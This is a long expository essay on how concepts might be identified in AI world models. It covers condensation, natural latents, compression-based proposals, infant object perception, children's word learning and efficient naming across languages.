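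In the three-token example, the shared concept depends on how the data are divided into variables. The data consist of four independent bits, which are the topic t and the choices of word w₁, w₂ and w₃. The tokens divide them into the pairs (t, w₁), (t, w₂) and (t, w₃), so the shared concept is t. Someone could instead divide them into (w₁, t), (w₁, w₂) and (w₁, w₃). The shared concept is then w₁, which records whether the first token is the first or second word on its list, and the topic appears in only one variable. Storing w₁ with all three tags again gives a perfect condensation. Each question takes exactly as many bits to answer as the matching question did under the first division, so the score gives no reason to prefer "animals or tools" to "first or second word on the list" as the shared concept.

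In practice, people choose the given variables, and their choice affects which concepts they find. Kirchner, who computed scores for features taken from small language models, used positions in the text as the given variables and notes that phrases or sections of a document would have produced a different set of concepts. Demski's account of coin flips also shows this dependence. In a version of condensation that uses actual strings instead of probabilities, recording a single flip takes one whole bit however biased the coin is, so storing the bias saves nothing when each given string is a single flip. Storing it becomes worthwhile when each string is a long run of flips.

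Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X₁ and X₂ as separate in space or time. This is a sensible default, since the gas example relies on it to pick out temperature, but their proofs don't require it and the theory doesn't derive it. Separating things in space helps with Daniel C's question about why nobody has a concept of half a strawberry plus half a table. Suppose an image consists of small patches, most of which show either strawberry or table. Condensation then stores the strawberry's ripeness with the tags for the strawberry patches, and the table's colour with the tags for the table patches. But if someone regroups the pixels so that every piece contains some of both, ripeness and table colour both have every piece in their scope. Each scope has only one latent variable, so condensation combines them into a single concept. Explaining why people don't have that concept would require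 explaining why they start with patches. Some researchers are trying to do this without assuming any division at all.

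## Proposals for deriving concepts without assuming a division of the world

One way to avoid choosing variables in advance is to start with whole objects and consider the shortest computer programs that could describe them. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million fair coin flips almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that prints it can do little better than contain the whole record. K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y given x as input, so it is small if y is nearly a copy of x. These lengths depend on the programming language, but switching languages changes them by at most a fixed amount.

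Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, used this measure to work out how single objects are related without repeated samples. If two strings take far fewer bits to describe together than separately, then probably either one influenced the other or something else influenced both.

A long match between two strings isn't enough to show that they are connected. In one example, two people each write down the same binary string of length 1,000, beginning 11001001. The string is π in binary, which a short program can print. Describing the two strings together rather than separately therefore saves very little, and the two people could easily have written the same string without talking to each other.

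### The algorithmic Markov condition

A Bayes net breaks a joint probability into one factor for each variable, given the variables that point to it. The *algorithmic Markov condition* does the same with program lengths. If a diagram correctly shows how the strings x₁ to xₙ came about, then, up to a constant,

K(x₁, …, xₙ) = K(x₁ | pa₁*) + … + K(xₙ | paₙ*)

Here paⱼ* is the shortest description of the strings with arrows pointing to xⱼ. Under this condition, the shortest way to describe all the strings is to describe how to make each one from its direct causes.

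Suppose x₁ is a record of 100,000 coin flips. Two clerks copy it by hand, and each gets 100 random entries wrong, which gives x₂ and x₃. An editor who has only the two copies then makes a final version, x₄, and tosses a coin wherever they disagree. The diagram has arrows from x₁ to both copies and from both copies to x₄, so the condition is

K(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = K(x₁) + K(x₂ | x₁*) + K(x₃ | x₁*) + K(x₄ | (x₂, x₃)*)

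| String | Cheapest way to produce it | Bits, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, the original | Store every flip | 100,000 |
| x₂, the first copy | Change 100 entries of the original | 1,140 |
| x₃, the second copy | Change 100 entries of the original | 1,140 |
| x₄, the final version | Record one choice for each of about 200 disagreements | 200 |

The total is about 102,500 bits, compared with 400,000 for storing the four strings separately.

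The condition can also show that a diagram is wrong. Suppose the second clerk had worked from the first clerk's copy. The second copy would then contain the first clerk's 100 mistakes as well as 100 new ones. Making the second copy from the original takes about 2,080 bits, but making it from the first copy takes only 1,140. The sum for the old diagram is about 940 bits too high, so the diagram fails the condition.

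Often several diagrams satisfy the condition. It takes as many bits to describe the original and then the first copy as to describe the first copy and then the original, so the condition can't show which came first. Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, explain that Janzing and Schölkopf dealt with this for probability distributions by postulating that the true direction of cause and effect gives the shorter description when one program describes the cause and a separate program describes how the effect depends on it. For example, a city's altitude affects its temperature, but heating the city wouldn't change its altitude. The rule connecting altitude to temperature is much the same whichever cities we look at.

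### Compressing several world models together

The algorithmic Markov condition starts from separate strings, just as a Bayes net starts from separate variables. Daniel C's proposal also uses the shortest joint description, but applies it to whole world models. Each model is a black-box function that takes observations and returns predictions or actions. The task is to find the shortest way to write several of these functions as combinations of smaller ones, some of which may belong to more than one model. A diagram shows which functions pass their results to which others, and each model's predictions come from a final function of its own. The lengths of all the smaller functions must add up to the joint complexity of the models.

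Suppose Alice loves strawberries and Bob is allergic to them. When they see one on the kitchen table, Alice expects a treat and Bob expects a rash. Let g be a program that determines whether an image contains a strawberry. Alice's model is then h_A(g(image)) and Bob's is h_B(g(image)), where h_A and h_B turn g's output into what each person expects. Suppose g takes 10,000 bits and h_A and h_B take 1,000 each.

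Alice's model alone gives no reason to separate g from h_A, because it takes 11,000 bits whether we divide it there, somewhere else, or not at all. But the two models take 22,000 bits if we store them separately and only 12,000 if they share g. The saving comes from everything the two agents do in the same way before they start to draw different conclusions. Neither agent uses the combination of half a strawberry and half a table, so a function for detecting it would save nothing.

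As stated, however, the proposal doesn't determine where the shared part ends. We could write one 12,000-bit program that computes all of Alice's and Bob's conclusions, and add two tiny functions, one to select Alice's conclusions and one to select Bob's. The total would still be about 12,000 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell's *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* adapts natural latents to program lengths, under conditions that would close this loophole. The shared part must belong to a nearly shortest description of all the strings together and to a nearly shortest description of each string alone. Only the strawberry program meets both requirements.

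| Shared part | Bits for both models (minimum 12,000) | Bits for Alice's model alone (minimum 11,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22,000 | 11,000 |
| The strawberry program | 12,000 | 11,000 |
| Everything both agents conclude | 12,000 | 12,000 |

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two candidates meet the requirements, a short program can compute each from the other, apart from a small error that grows with the logarithm of the lengths involved. In their example, a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. If the customer sorts drinks by colour and the bartender sorts them by alcohol content, the customer may expect a blue drink and get a pink one. The theorem explains how they could settle on the same categories after a single example. But it assumes that both people already divide the bar into individual drinks, which Wentworth and Lorell call their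 "most egregious simplification". Daniel C's proposal doesn't need this assumption, because whole world models are already separate objects that belong to different agents.

The two requirements cover only what all the models share. Suppose one agent thinks about strawberries and tables, a second only about strawberries and a third only about tables. A program for strawberries and a program for tables take about the same number of bits whether we store them as two parts or as one. Total length is therefore no reason to separate them into two concepts.

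A reply to Wentworth's *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (2025) suggests that different agents use different information in different situations, and that separate handles let each of them fetch only what it needs. Condensation formalises much the same idea by counting how much an agent has to read. The proposal probably needs to measure this as well as total length.

### Objections to looking for shared programs

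Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, because nobody can always tell whether a short program that is still running will eventually print the right string. Researchers who found a 12,000-bit description of Alice's and Bob's models therefore couldn't rule out a shorter one with different parts.

Janzing and Schölkopf suggest computable substitutes, such as counting only programs that finish within a time limit. A more common substitute is *minimum description length*. Researchers choose a class of models in advance, then pick the model in that class that minimises the total bits needed to describe the model and the data given the model. According to Marx and Vreeken, methods based on minimum description length are among the best for telling cause from effect. But these methods work on variables that someone has already named, and choosing the class reintroduces a preference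 that doesn't come from the data.

*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025) also aims to find concepts by compression. A reply in its discussion is that the impossibility result covers every possible string, while the real world has a particular structure that a method could exploit. This is a fair response to the claim that the task is impossible, but it doesn't supply such a method.

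Agents may also share programs that no one would call concepts. Suppose 4,000 of the strawberry program's 10,000 bits detect edges in an image, and a third agent who knows only about chairs detects edges the same way. The shortest joint description would make edge detection a separate part, shared by more agents than the strawberry concept. Simple arithmetic would also be a shared part. We could ignore very short programs, since sharing one means little, as with π, but an edge detector may be longer than the programs for many real concepts. The proposal has no way to pick out the parts that refer to things in the kitchen.

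Agents can also share a concept without sharing a program for recognising it. If Alice recognises strawberries by sight and Bob by smell, their programs may have nothing in common until each has decided that there is a strawberry.

Daniel C points out that we could check for a shared part even if we knew only how the models behave, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on what a function does, not on how a particular machine computes it. Two networks with completely different internal workings could therefore count as sharing g. But g might not exist as a separate part of either network, in which case researchers could describe what the networks have in common without knowing where to find it in either one.

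The best description may also not be unique. Suppose the shared program returns strawberry ripeness and table height. Another version could return the two mixtures from the rotated kitchen, with each agent's own function converting them back. The conversion takes a few lines of code, well within the fixed amount by which program lengths vary between programming languages, so program length isn't a reliable reason to prefer ripeness to a mixture.

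The most practical objection is that nobody has a human world model written as a program, so there is nothing to compare with the AI's model. Daniel C has a partial answer. The method needs several models, but they can all come from one agent. An agent that is unsure about the world has many hypotheses, and each can serve as a model.

### Concepts that all likely hypotheses share

*Abstractions as Redundant Information*, an earlier essay by Wentworth, treats concepts as information repeated in many parts of the world, such as the fact that pencils usually have a graphite core. In a dialogue with fellow researchers Dalcy and Alfred Harwood, Daniel C instead looks for information repeated across hypotheses.

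The setting is *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the observations so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. New observations rule out some programs, so the best hypothesis keeps changing. A concept survives a change only if the new hypothesis also contains it. Nobody knows in advance which hypothesis will turn out best, so the concepts most likely to survive are those that all the likely hypotheses share. Each hypothesis then consists of the shared part plus what distinguishes it from the others.

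For example, a person might believe that chairs are made of atoms and later learn that they are made of quantum fields. If their concept of a chair contains only what a wide range of theories about chairs have in common, they can keep making the same predictions about sitting on one.

Daniel C also sketches how a learner might find the shared part.

1. Find the smallest set of components that reproduces the observations so far.
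2. Add new components at random, favouring simple ones.
3. Prefer an original set that still reproduces the observations accurately after such additions.

Each addition turns the original set into a different hypothesis, so a set that survives many additions is a good candidate for what those hypotheses share. Searching all possible programs this way would be as impossible as calculating their complexity, and the dialogue contains no worked example.

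Harwood doubts that concepts survive in this way. People have a built-in sense of physics in which things move when you shove them. Someone who learns relativity and quantum mechanics still uses that sense to carry a chair into another room, because it is quick and good enough. On Harwood's account, this person's ontology has changed completely, and they have kept the old one only as a quick approximation.

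Daniel C replies that both views are reasonable. New theories usually reproduce the predictions of old ones wherever the old ones worked, which physicists call the *correspondence principle*. A description of how quantum mechanics differs from classical mechanics is also much shorter than a description of quantum mechanics from scratch, so the two theories share information. Daniel C prefers to concentrate on this shared information because anyone doing ontology identification has only today's theories and observations, and the result has to keep working after the theories change.

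The reply gives a good reason to want concepts that survive, but it doesn't show that they exist. Hypotheses that fit the same past observations agree about the past, but they can still be made of different parts. A concept can also appear in every theory people take seriously and later disappear. In the middle of the eighteenth century, many chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist in later chemistry. A search over every possible program would have included hypotheses without phlogiston, but no real agent can make that search.

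Harwood's distinction also matters for goals. A rough idea of a chair is good enough for an AI to move furniture, but an approximation can fail in situations nobody has encountered, and a powerful AI may create such situations. If an AI keeps "diamond" only as a convenient summary of a deeper theory, its designers need to know what it will do where the two conflict.

Shared content may also be a result of having concepts rather than their source. A person may start with a general idea of trees and then form detailed guesses about how many trees are in a forest. All the guesses mention trees because the general idea came first. Daniel C accepts that minds probably work this way, since comparing many detailed hypotheses would be slow, but expects that the comparison would recover the same general idea.

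### Relational completeness

Even if researchers found a stable part of an AI's model, they would still have to interpret it. Knowing that a neuron has the value 0.8 is little help, because its meaning depends on how the network computes and uses it. If the rest of the network changes, the same value may mean something else. Daniel C calls a unit *relationally complete* if it carries enough of this information for someone to interpret it without examining the rest of the network.

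The basic construction stores each value x together with the function f that produced it. The meaning of the pair (f, x) is the set of inputs for which f returns x. The number 1 means nothing by itself, but if f counts the red halves of the strawberry image, then (f, 1) means "only the left half is red, or only the right half is". A second function could take this pair and report whether at least one half is red without referring back to the image, because the pair includes the rule for counting.

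Repeating this step lets us build units of any complexity from sensory inputs, and each unit needs to describe only the units it uses directly. Daniel C notes that the simple version doesn't specify the order in which to apply the functions, and adds a rule to each unit that specifies which other results it needs first. Such units could help with words like "behind", which people can immediately apply to objects they have never seen.

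Harwood accepted the proof but questioned its assumption that sensory inputs already have a meaning of their own. Two people can hear the same speech, but only the one who knows the language understands it. Daniel C answered that "meaning" refers to the set of environments that could have produced the input, which doesn't depend on the listener. Working out how people should interpret that set is an additional task.

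This answer makes the definition consistent but limits what the definition can do. In the vault example, any unit the AI computes from the video has the same meaning whether the diamond is safe or a thief has hidden the theft. The AI may have good reason to think one case is more likely, perhaps because it knows what its own actions will do, but a set of possible environments doesn't record how likely each one is.

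### Translation, environments and minds

The proposals so far look for concepts in what several models have in common. Wentworth compares this approach with two others, and starts by asking why a water bottle seems like a thing when its left half seems much less like one. Wentworth calls an answer to such a question an *ontological foundation*, and groups the known foundations by whether they rely on translation, the structure of the environment or the structure of minds.

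Agents have two reasons to favour concepts that translate well. People can only talk to each other if most of their words refer to roughly matching concepts, and an agent's goals will last longer if they use concepts that still work after it learns more. The natural latent theorem is relevant because it identifies concepts that one agent can always compute from another's. "Water bottle" translates well in both ways, because a listener can easily tell which object the speaker means, and a new theory of plastic is unlikely to change that. The left half of the bottle can still be a concept, since people can also describe it and point to it, but they will probably seldom need a separate word for it.

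The environment may favour certain concepts whatever the agent is like. For example, if an agent's measurements of a gas are slightly imprecise, the gas's chaotic motion soon leaves the agent with only a few useful summary quantities, such as temperature and pressure. A very wide range of agents would therefore benefit from those concepts.

*The Telephone Theorem* generalises the point. Physical influences pass from each place to its neighbours, so information that travels far passes through many stages, like a message in the children's game of telephone. Over a long enough distance, the only information that survives is what every stage passes on almost perfectly. If each stage has a 1% chance of reversing a yes-or-no message, then after 200 stages the message is right only about 51% of the time, hardly better than a guess.

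Wentworth's approach still assumes a division of the world into small physical variables that affect their neighbours. This is a much weaker assumption than a list of drinks in a bar, because it doesn't require anyone to have already identified gases or bottles. The approach explains temperature better than it explains strawberries, because a strawberry on a table isn't mainly a quantity that survives over long distances. Wentworth says that a fuller theory would also show that the information that survives over long distances has a particular form, in which each part involves only a few variables.

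The last possibility is that training and evolution tend to produce minds with the same internal parts. Wentworth suggests that most of the settings that let a neural network do its task well might use similar interfaces for passing information between parts of the network, because there are many more ways to build a good network with these interfaces than without them. Networks trained separately for the same task would then end up with the same interfaces. Wentworth says this might not be true.

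Ideally, researchers would develop all three approaches and find that they pick out the same concepts. Agreement would be stronger evidence than any one approach could provide, because the three start from different assumptions. So far, only the translation approach has anything close to a finished theorem.

A second reply to Wentworth's post proposes ease of understanding as another foundation for concepts. Two programs can behave identically even if one has long, tangled functions with repeated code and the other has short functions that each do one job. Even a superintelligent programmer would find the second easier to reason about. But training rewards performance, so it doesn't favor networks that are easy to understand unless they have to examine their own workings. If this is right, the concepts that work best for people checking an AI may not be the ones the AI uses.

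### A different route through compression

*Research Agenda*, a 2025 post that introduces a series on building readable world models, proposes building a new model from data instead of matching an AI's concepts to ours. It argues that the shortest lossless description of a large and varied body of data would also be well organised, because it would store each piece of shared information only once. If we measure length in a language people can read, such as Python, the description should be readable too. The compression process might switch to a more efficient language, but it would have to define that language in Python first, and the shortest definition should be a chain of simple steps that people could follow.

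*Part 1* of the same series describes a way to extract a hierarchy of concepts from a list of variables, including facts that only show up when we look at several variables together. For the staircase lamp and its two switches, giving such a fact its own variable produces a description with three bits instead of two. The organised description is therefore longer than the shortest one, which conflicts with the series' central claim. *Part 1* acknowledges the problem and suggests that it may disappear once the description has to cover the model's own rules as well as the data.

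The procedure also examines every possible group of variables, and 30 variables have more than a billion groups. *Part 1* leaves finding a faster method to future work.

A commenter on *Research Agenda* objects that a model could always include more. For example, someone could study whether the wrinkles in a wool shirt depend on what the sheep ate. In the commenter's view, only an agent that wants something has a reason to study one question and ignore another. The reply is that people can control what the model includes by choosing the data. That would work, but the concepts would then depend partly on what those people thought was important. Condensation's concepts similarly depend on the questions that visitors ask.

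### Concepts that regroup

The first reply to Wentworth's post also expresses doubt about finding human concepts in the fixed interfaces of a network, because human concepts connect with each other differently in different contexts. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* calls this problem *shifting structures*. Its main example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A pattern called a glider changes shape as it moves, and after four steps it returns to its original shape one cell further along a diagonal. People see one moving object, but no fixed set of cells makes up the glider.

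This also happens constantly outside the grid. The cells in a person's eye respond to a dog one moment and a bus the next. The words on a newspaper's front page refer to different events each day. A dog remains the same dog while the cells in its body change, and "animal" applies to creatures with very different organs. The theorems about natural latents and condensation are hard to apply to such cases because they start from a fixed list of variables and describe what those variables have in common.

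One suggestion in the replies to Wentworth is to compare what happens at an object's boundary. If the predictions there stay much the same after we allow for movement, we can treat it as the same object in a new place. This works for a glider or a dog, as long as we already know roughly where the boundary is.

*Research Agenda* describes a circularity that makes the general problem hard. To learn a concept, a system needs many examples of the same kind of thing. To collect them, it has to recognise that they are the same kind even when they look different or appear in different places, which seems to require already having the concept. The post describes work on resolving this circularity as barely begun.

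Some proposals look promising in simple cases. In a discussion of *Part 2*, Daniel C compares concepts to functions in a program, where the result of one function can determine which to run next. Once a system has found the glider's position, it knows which cells to examine for its shape. Another commenter would start by marking every cell that changed over the last thousand steps, which reveals the glider's trail without requiring a concept of a glider. This method still assumes that change is a sign that something is worth grouping together. That assumption is much simpler than a list of objects, and experiments can test whether people begin with similar assumptions.

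## Experiments on how people divide the world into things and kinds

Infants a few months old use movement to decide which parts of a scene belong together. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, put a wooden block in front of a long black rod, so that only the rod's top and bottom showed. An adult sees one rod that continues behind the block, although two short rods would look the same.

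### One rod or two

Infants can't report what they see, but they look less and less at a display as it becomes familiar, and longer again when something seems new. In the first experiment, 16 infants aged about four months watched the rod slide from side to side behind the block until their looking times had fallen by half. The researchers then removed the block and alternately showed them a complete rod and two short rods with a gap where the block had been. If the infants had perceived a single rod behind the block, they should find the complete rod familiar and look longer at the two short rods.

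For the first two experiments, the table shows the average rise in looking time, in seconds, when infants first saw each rod without the block. Each row is a different group of 16 infants.

| What the infants watched first | Complete rod | Rod with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends moving together behind the block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Top end moving, bottom end still | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Both ends still behind the block | 3.5 | 4.6 |
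| Complete rod, still, in front of the block | −0.1 | 8.9 |
| Rod with a gap, still, in front of the block | 2.1 | −2.0 |

The second row rules out the possibility that infants just like looking at broken rods. The third row is more surprising because, without movement, the infants seemed to have no opinion about whether the two ends were connected, even though the ends had the same colour and lined up perfectly. A further experiment used a gap wider than the block, so parts of the rod the infants had seen were missing. This time they looked longer at the pieces, so they had been paying attention to the still rod.

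Half of the infants who saw the sliding rod were really seeing two pieces moving in step, which they couldn't have known from the images. Whether the ends are connected is a latent variable, and infants' looking times depend on what they infer about it. This is some evidence for the second step of the argument, that people's models contain hidden things as well as appearances. The infants' tendency to treat ends that move together as connected is also an example of the inductive bias that Locatello and colleagues proved any such learner needs. This bias is usually correct, because separate sticks rarely move in step. But looking times can't show whether an infant's brain stores the rod as a distinct unit.

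Kellman and Spelke proposed that infants conceive of the world as made of things that are connected, move independently of one another and persist as they move. Gestalt psychologists had instead expected infants to group things by similarity and simple shape. Later work on adjacent objects fits Kellman and Spelke's proposal. Streri (1993) reports in *Modality specific and amodal aspects of object perception* that infants of three to five months treat two adjacent objects as one if the objects move rigidly together, and that differences in colour and shape matter much less. Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1993) found in *Gestalt relations and object perception* that even nine-month-olds were only weakly sensitive to these differences.

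Spelke developed this view into a set of principles. *Cohesion* means that an object is a connected body whose parts stay together when it moves, and *continuity* means that it travels along an unbroken path. Other lists add solidity, gravity and inertia, but *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* argues that gravity and inertia describe how objects behave, not what they are. Animals and people also violate the inertia principle whenever they change direction on their own.

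Cohesion rules out most of the philosophers' strange objects. If someone picks up the strawberry, the strawberry half of Daniel C's half strawberry plus half table moves and the table half stays put. Similarly, the front of a trout moves without the back of a turkey. Cohesion also rules out incars, which were harder to dismiss on statistical grounds. As a car drives out of a garage, the part inside and the part outside move rigidly together, so an infant would presumably count them as one thing.

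Infants apply the principle to surfaces they have already picked out from the background, so it explains how people get from surfaces to objects but not how they get from light to surfaces.

### Newborns, a chimpanzee and some birds

Newborns did badly on the original task. In *Newborn Infant's Perception of Partly Occluded Objects*, Slater, Johnson and colleagues (1996) showed them a display with several cues that a partly hidden rod was complete. Afterwards they looked longer at a complete rod, as if they had seen only the two visible pieces. Two-month-olds succeeded at similar tasks, which suggested that infants might learn about hidden parts in their first weeks.

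But the newborns may only have had trouble seeing the motion. Valenza, Leo and Simion (2006), in *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants*, switched to stroboscopic motion, where a series of still images appears to move. Infants with an average age of 72 hours then perceived the object as one connected unit. In later experiments in *Early development of object unity* (2011), Valenza again found perceptual completion in newborns and concluded that it works from birth "given the right conditions".

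Whether people learn this bias or are born with it matters for ontology identification. If two months of watching things move were enough to produce it, a machine trained on similar scenes might acquire it too. The newborn results make it more likely that evolution supplied at least part of the bias. A machine would then have to get that part some other way, though it might still be able to learn it from data.

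Other species also fill in hidden parts. According to *Pacman in the sky with shadows*, a study of chimpanzees and humans, researchers have found the ability in several primates and some birds. In one of those experiments, an adult chimpanzee learned to match rectangles that were either whole or in two pieces. When a large object covered the middle of the sample, she consistently chose the whole one. That result comes from a single chimpanzee, but the results for birds are interesting because their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, these species share the ability because they all live among solid things that get in front of one another. But they also inherited eyes and nervous systems from common ancestors, so this isn't a clean test of whether unrelated minds converge.

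### What children take a new word to mean

Quine's linguist couldn't tell by pointing whether "gavagai" meant a rabbit or its parts. Children have the same problem with every noun they learn, and they mostly solve it by assuming that the word names a whole object.

Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke (1991), in *Ontological Categories Guide Young Children's Inductions of Word Meaning*, showed two-year-olds an unfamiliar solid object, such as a copper T-shaped pipe fitting, and gave it a made-up name. The children then chose whether a plastic fitting of the same shape or some loose bits of copper had the same name. They usually chose the plastic fitting. When the sample was a soft substance, such as hand cream, arranged in a shape, they usually chose more of the same substance in a different shape. Even children who didn't yet use the grammar that separates "a cup" from "some water"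 made this distinction, so they probably hadn't learned it from language.

A bias towards whole objects would make words for parts very hard to learn if nothing could override it. Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel (1988) found that three- and four-year-olds usually took a new word for an unfamiliar object to name the whole thing, even when the object had a conspicuous part. Children who already knew a word for the whole object were much more likely to override this bias and apply the new word to the part. Children tend to assume that each thing has only one name, though they can relax this assumption too. In *Conceptual and linguistic biases in children's word learning*, children aged three to five were less likely to treat two animal names as mutually exclusive if they heard that the animals were alike inside.

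Children also need very few examples. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum (2007) taught preschool children a made-up word using either one Dalmatian or three as examples. Children who saw three mostly restricted the word to Dalmatians, while those who saw one extended it more readily to other dogs. If the examples are drawn at random from the things the word applies to, the probability of n examples under a meaning that covers N things is (1/N)ⁿ.

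Suppose a picture book shows 40 dogs, of which five are Dalmatians, and a child hears a new word used for one of the Dalmatians. If the example was picked at random from the dogs the word applies to, it favours the meaning "Dalmatian" over "dog" by 40 to 5, or 8 to 1. A child who expects new words to name familiar kinds such as dogs might still choose "dog". Three Dalmatians picked this way favour the narrow meaning by 8³, or 512 to 1, because if the word meant "dog", three random examples would rarely all be Dalmatians.

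The calculation works only on meanings the child is prepared to consider. It doesn't help the child choose between "green" and "grue" if both apply to the same number of emeralds. Children can learn from three examples because they start with a short list of likely meanings, and because the adult who is pointing has much the same list.

The features used to group objects into kinds may vary between species. Children tend to extend a solid object's name to other objects with the same shape, while a commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* mentions studies in which dogs rely more on size and texture. The commenter wonders whether useful concepts depend on an animal's goals. That seems plausible for kinds, even if dogs and children agree on where one object ends and another begins.

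### Bottles, jars and colours

Adults agree about where one object ends and another begins, but they don't always agree about which objects are bottles. In *Knowing versus Naming*, Barbara Malt and colleagues (1999) asked speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese to name 60 everyday containers and judge how similar they were. The three groups judged similarity in much the same way but grouped the containers differently when naming them. For example, Chinese speakers used one word for many things that English speakers divided into bottles and jars.

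If similarity alone determined which things share a name, the names would have matched across languages as closely as the similarity judgements did. So something else, probably including each language's history, also influences where the boundaries fall. That doesn't make the boundaries arbitrary, and research on colour gives a good idea of how much they can vary between languages.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, used a survey in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrial societies named 330 coloured chips. They added similar data for English. They then treated a vocabulary as a compromise between *complexity*, the number of bits a word carries about what the speaker has in mind, and *accuracy*, the number of bits it gives a listener about the actual colour. An efficient vocabulary minimises

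complexity − β × accuracy

where β sets how much accuracy is worth.

A small example with four equally common shades, two reds and two blues, shows how this favours some groupings over others. A person who sees one red is 60% sure which red it is and thinks it might be the other, but never mistakes it for a blue. The same goes for the blues. With β = 1.1, four possible vocabularies score as follows (lower is better).

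| Vocabulary | Complexity, bits | Accuracy, bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One word for reds, one for blues | 1 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Two words, each for one red and one blue | 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| A word for each shade | 2 | 1.03 | 0.87 |

The third vocabulary groups dissimilar shades together, which is like treating half a strawberry and half a table as one object. It takes as much effort to use as "red" and "blue" but gives the listener almost no information. Having a separate word for each shade isn't worth the effort either, because people can hardly tell the two reds apart.

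Real vocabularies scored close to the best possible. For each language, the researchers made 39 imaginary versions by shifting all its colour names around the colour wheel by the same amount. In 93% of the languages, the real vocabulary was more efficient than every imaginary version, and in the others it was more efficient than most of them. Rotation makes a difference here, unlike in the rotated kitchen, because the space of colours that people perceive is uneven.

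Languages can still differ a lot, with some having a few broad colour words and others many narrow ones. Small changes in β account for much of this difference, and the fitted values were all only slightly above 1. There is therefore a range of good vocabularies rather than a single best one, and most conceivable vocabularies fall outside that range.

The theory wrongly predicts that a language with very few colour words will have one for yellow, when such languages actually have words for black, white and red. The researchers also had to estimate how often people need to talk about each colour, and they did this from the naming data itself. To guard against circularity, they tested the estimate on languages they hadn't used to make it. When they assumed instead that people need to talk about all colours equally often, the average loss of efficiency rose from 0.18 to 0.24, and the predicted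 categories matched the real ones less well.

Besides compression, the calculation depends on how people perceive colour and what they need to communicate about it (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018, *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*). A machine with a different kind of camera, or different reasons to talk about colour, could compress just as well and end up with different words. The pressure to compress seems more general. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) found that networks playing a colour game developed vocabularies about as efficient as human ones, and that this efficiency depended on the networks having to send discrete signals.

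### From colours to containers and grammar

Containers are a harder test than colours, because they differ in many more ways and people invent new ones. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues, 2019) used names that 32 Dutch speakers, 30 French speakers and 30 bilinguals had given to 192 pictures of household containers. Another 65 Dutch speakers had sorted the pictures into piles, which gave a measure of similarity.

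The Dutch and French container names had efficiency losses of 0.16 and 0.18. When the researchers shuffled which containers the words applied to, the average losses were 0.29 and 0.31, and none of the 10,000 shuffled versions for each language did as well as the real one. But the theory predicted that both languages would distinguish what French speakers call a *bouteille* from what they call a *flacon*, and Dutch doesn't. All the similarity judgements came from Dutch speakers, and the two languages are close neighbours, so the result is only weak evidence of how much container names can vary around the world.

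Newer work extends the approach beyond physical things. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) applies it to words for relatives, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) cites near-optimal results for pronouns and for markers of number and tense. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, review similar explanations for words such as "many" and "few". If many people in Amsterdam ride a heavy bike to work, then many people there ride a bike to work. "Few" allows the reverse inference, from bikes to heavy bikes. A word meaning "an even number of" would allow neither, since one extra cyclist makes a true sentence false. Linguists have proposed that no language has a simple word like that.

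Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe two explanations for such patterns: some meanings are easier to learn, and some make communication more efficient. Either would support the hope that an AI will share some human concepts other than those of objects. However, they warn that the models behind these explanations simplify a great deal, and that researchers often disagree about which words belong to the category a proposed universal covers.

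### Chairs and minds that never sit

A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* worries that "chair" may not be a natural abstraction. Rocking chairs, stools, office chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common physically. They are united by the fact that one person can sit on them, which the commenter considers a different kind of unity from that of dogs or of a gas. A mind that never sits might have no reason to group them.

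Examining one dog closely teaches you about the organs, bones and diseases of dogs you have never met, but examining a stool teaches you very little about what an office chair is made of or how many legs it has. You do learn that the office chair's seat will hold a person's weight, is roughly as wide as a person, and is probably about knee height. These facts hold from chair to chair because human bodies are much alike.

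So the regularity exists, but much of it is in how people behave rather than in the furniture itself. A mind that never sits would still benefit from the concept if it had to predict where tired people will go, or explain the height of bus seats. In terms of condensation, "chair" is worth its own notebook if some of the questions are about people. A system that learned only from the shapes and materials of objects would have much less reason to form the concept. This answers the objection for an AI that has learned from a lot of human behaviour or writing, but it requires accepting the commenter's main point, that the concept depends on what people use the objects for.

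Even an object's use doesn't determine which category people put it in. English speakers distinguish chairs from sofas by whether they seat one person or several, while Chinese speakers go by whether the seat is hard or upholstered. Both groups have the same bodies and sit just as often, so a mind could understand sitting perfectly and still not know which seats to bring when asked for a chair.

Experiments give mixed evidence about how much an artefact's function matters to children. Four-year-olds will name a new artefact by its function, even when its appearance suggests a different name, if the function explains its shape. But in *Conceptual and linguistic biases in children's word learning*, information about function had no effect on how four-year-olds interpreted the names of artefacts. The results may differ because many artificial test objects, unlike a real chair, have functions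 with no obvious connection to their shape.

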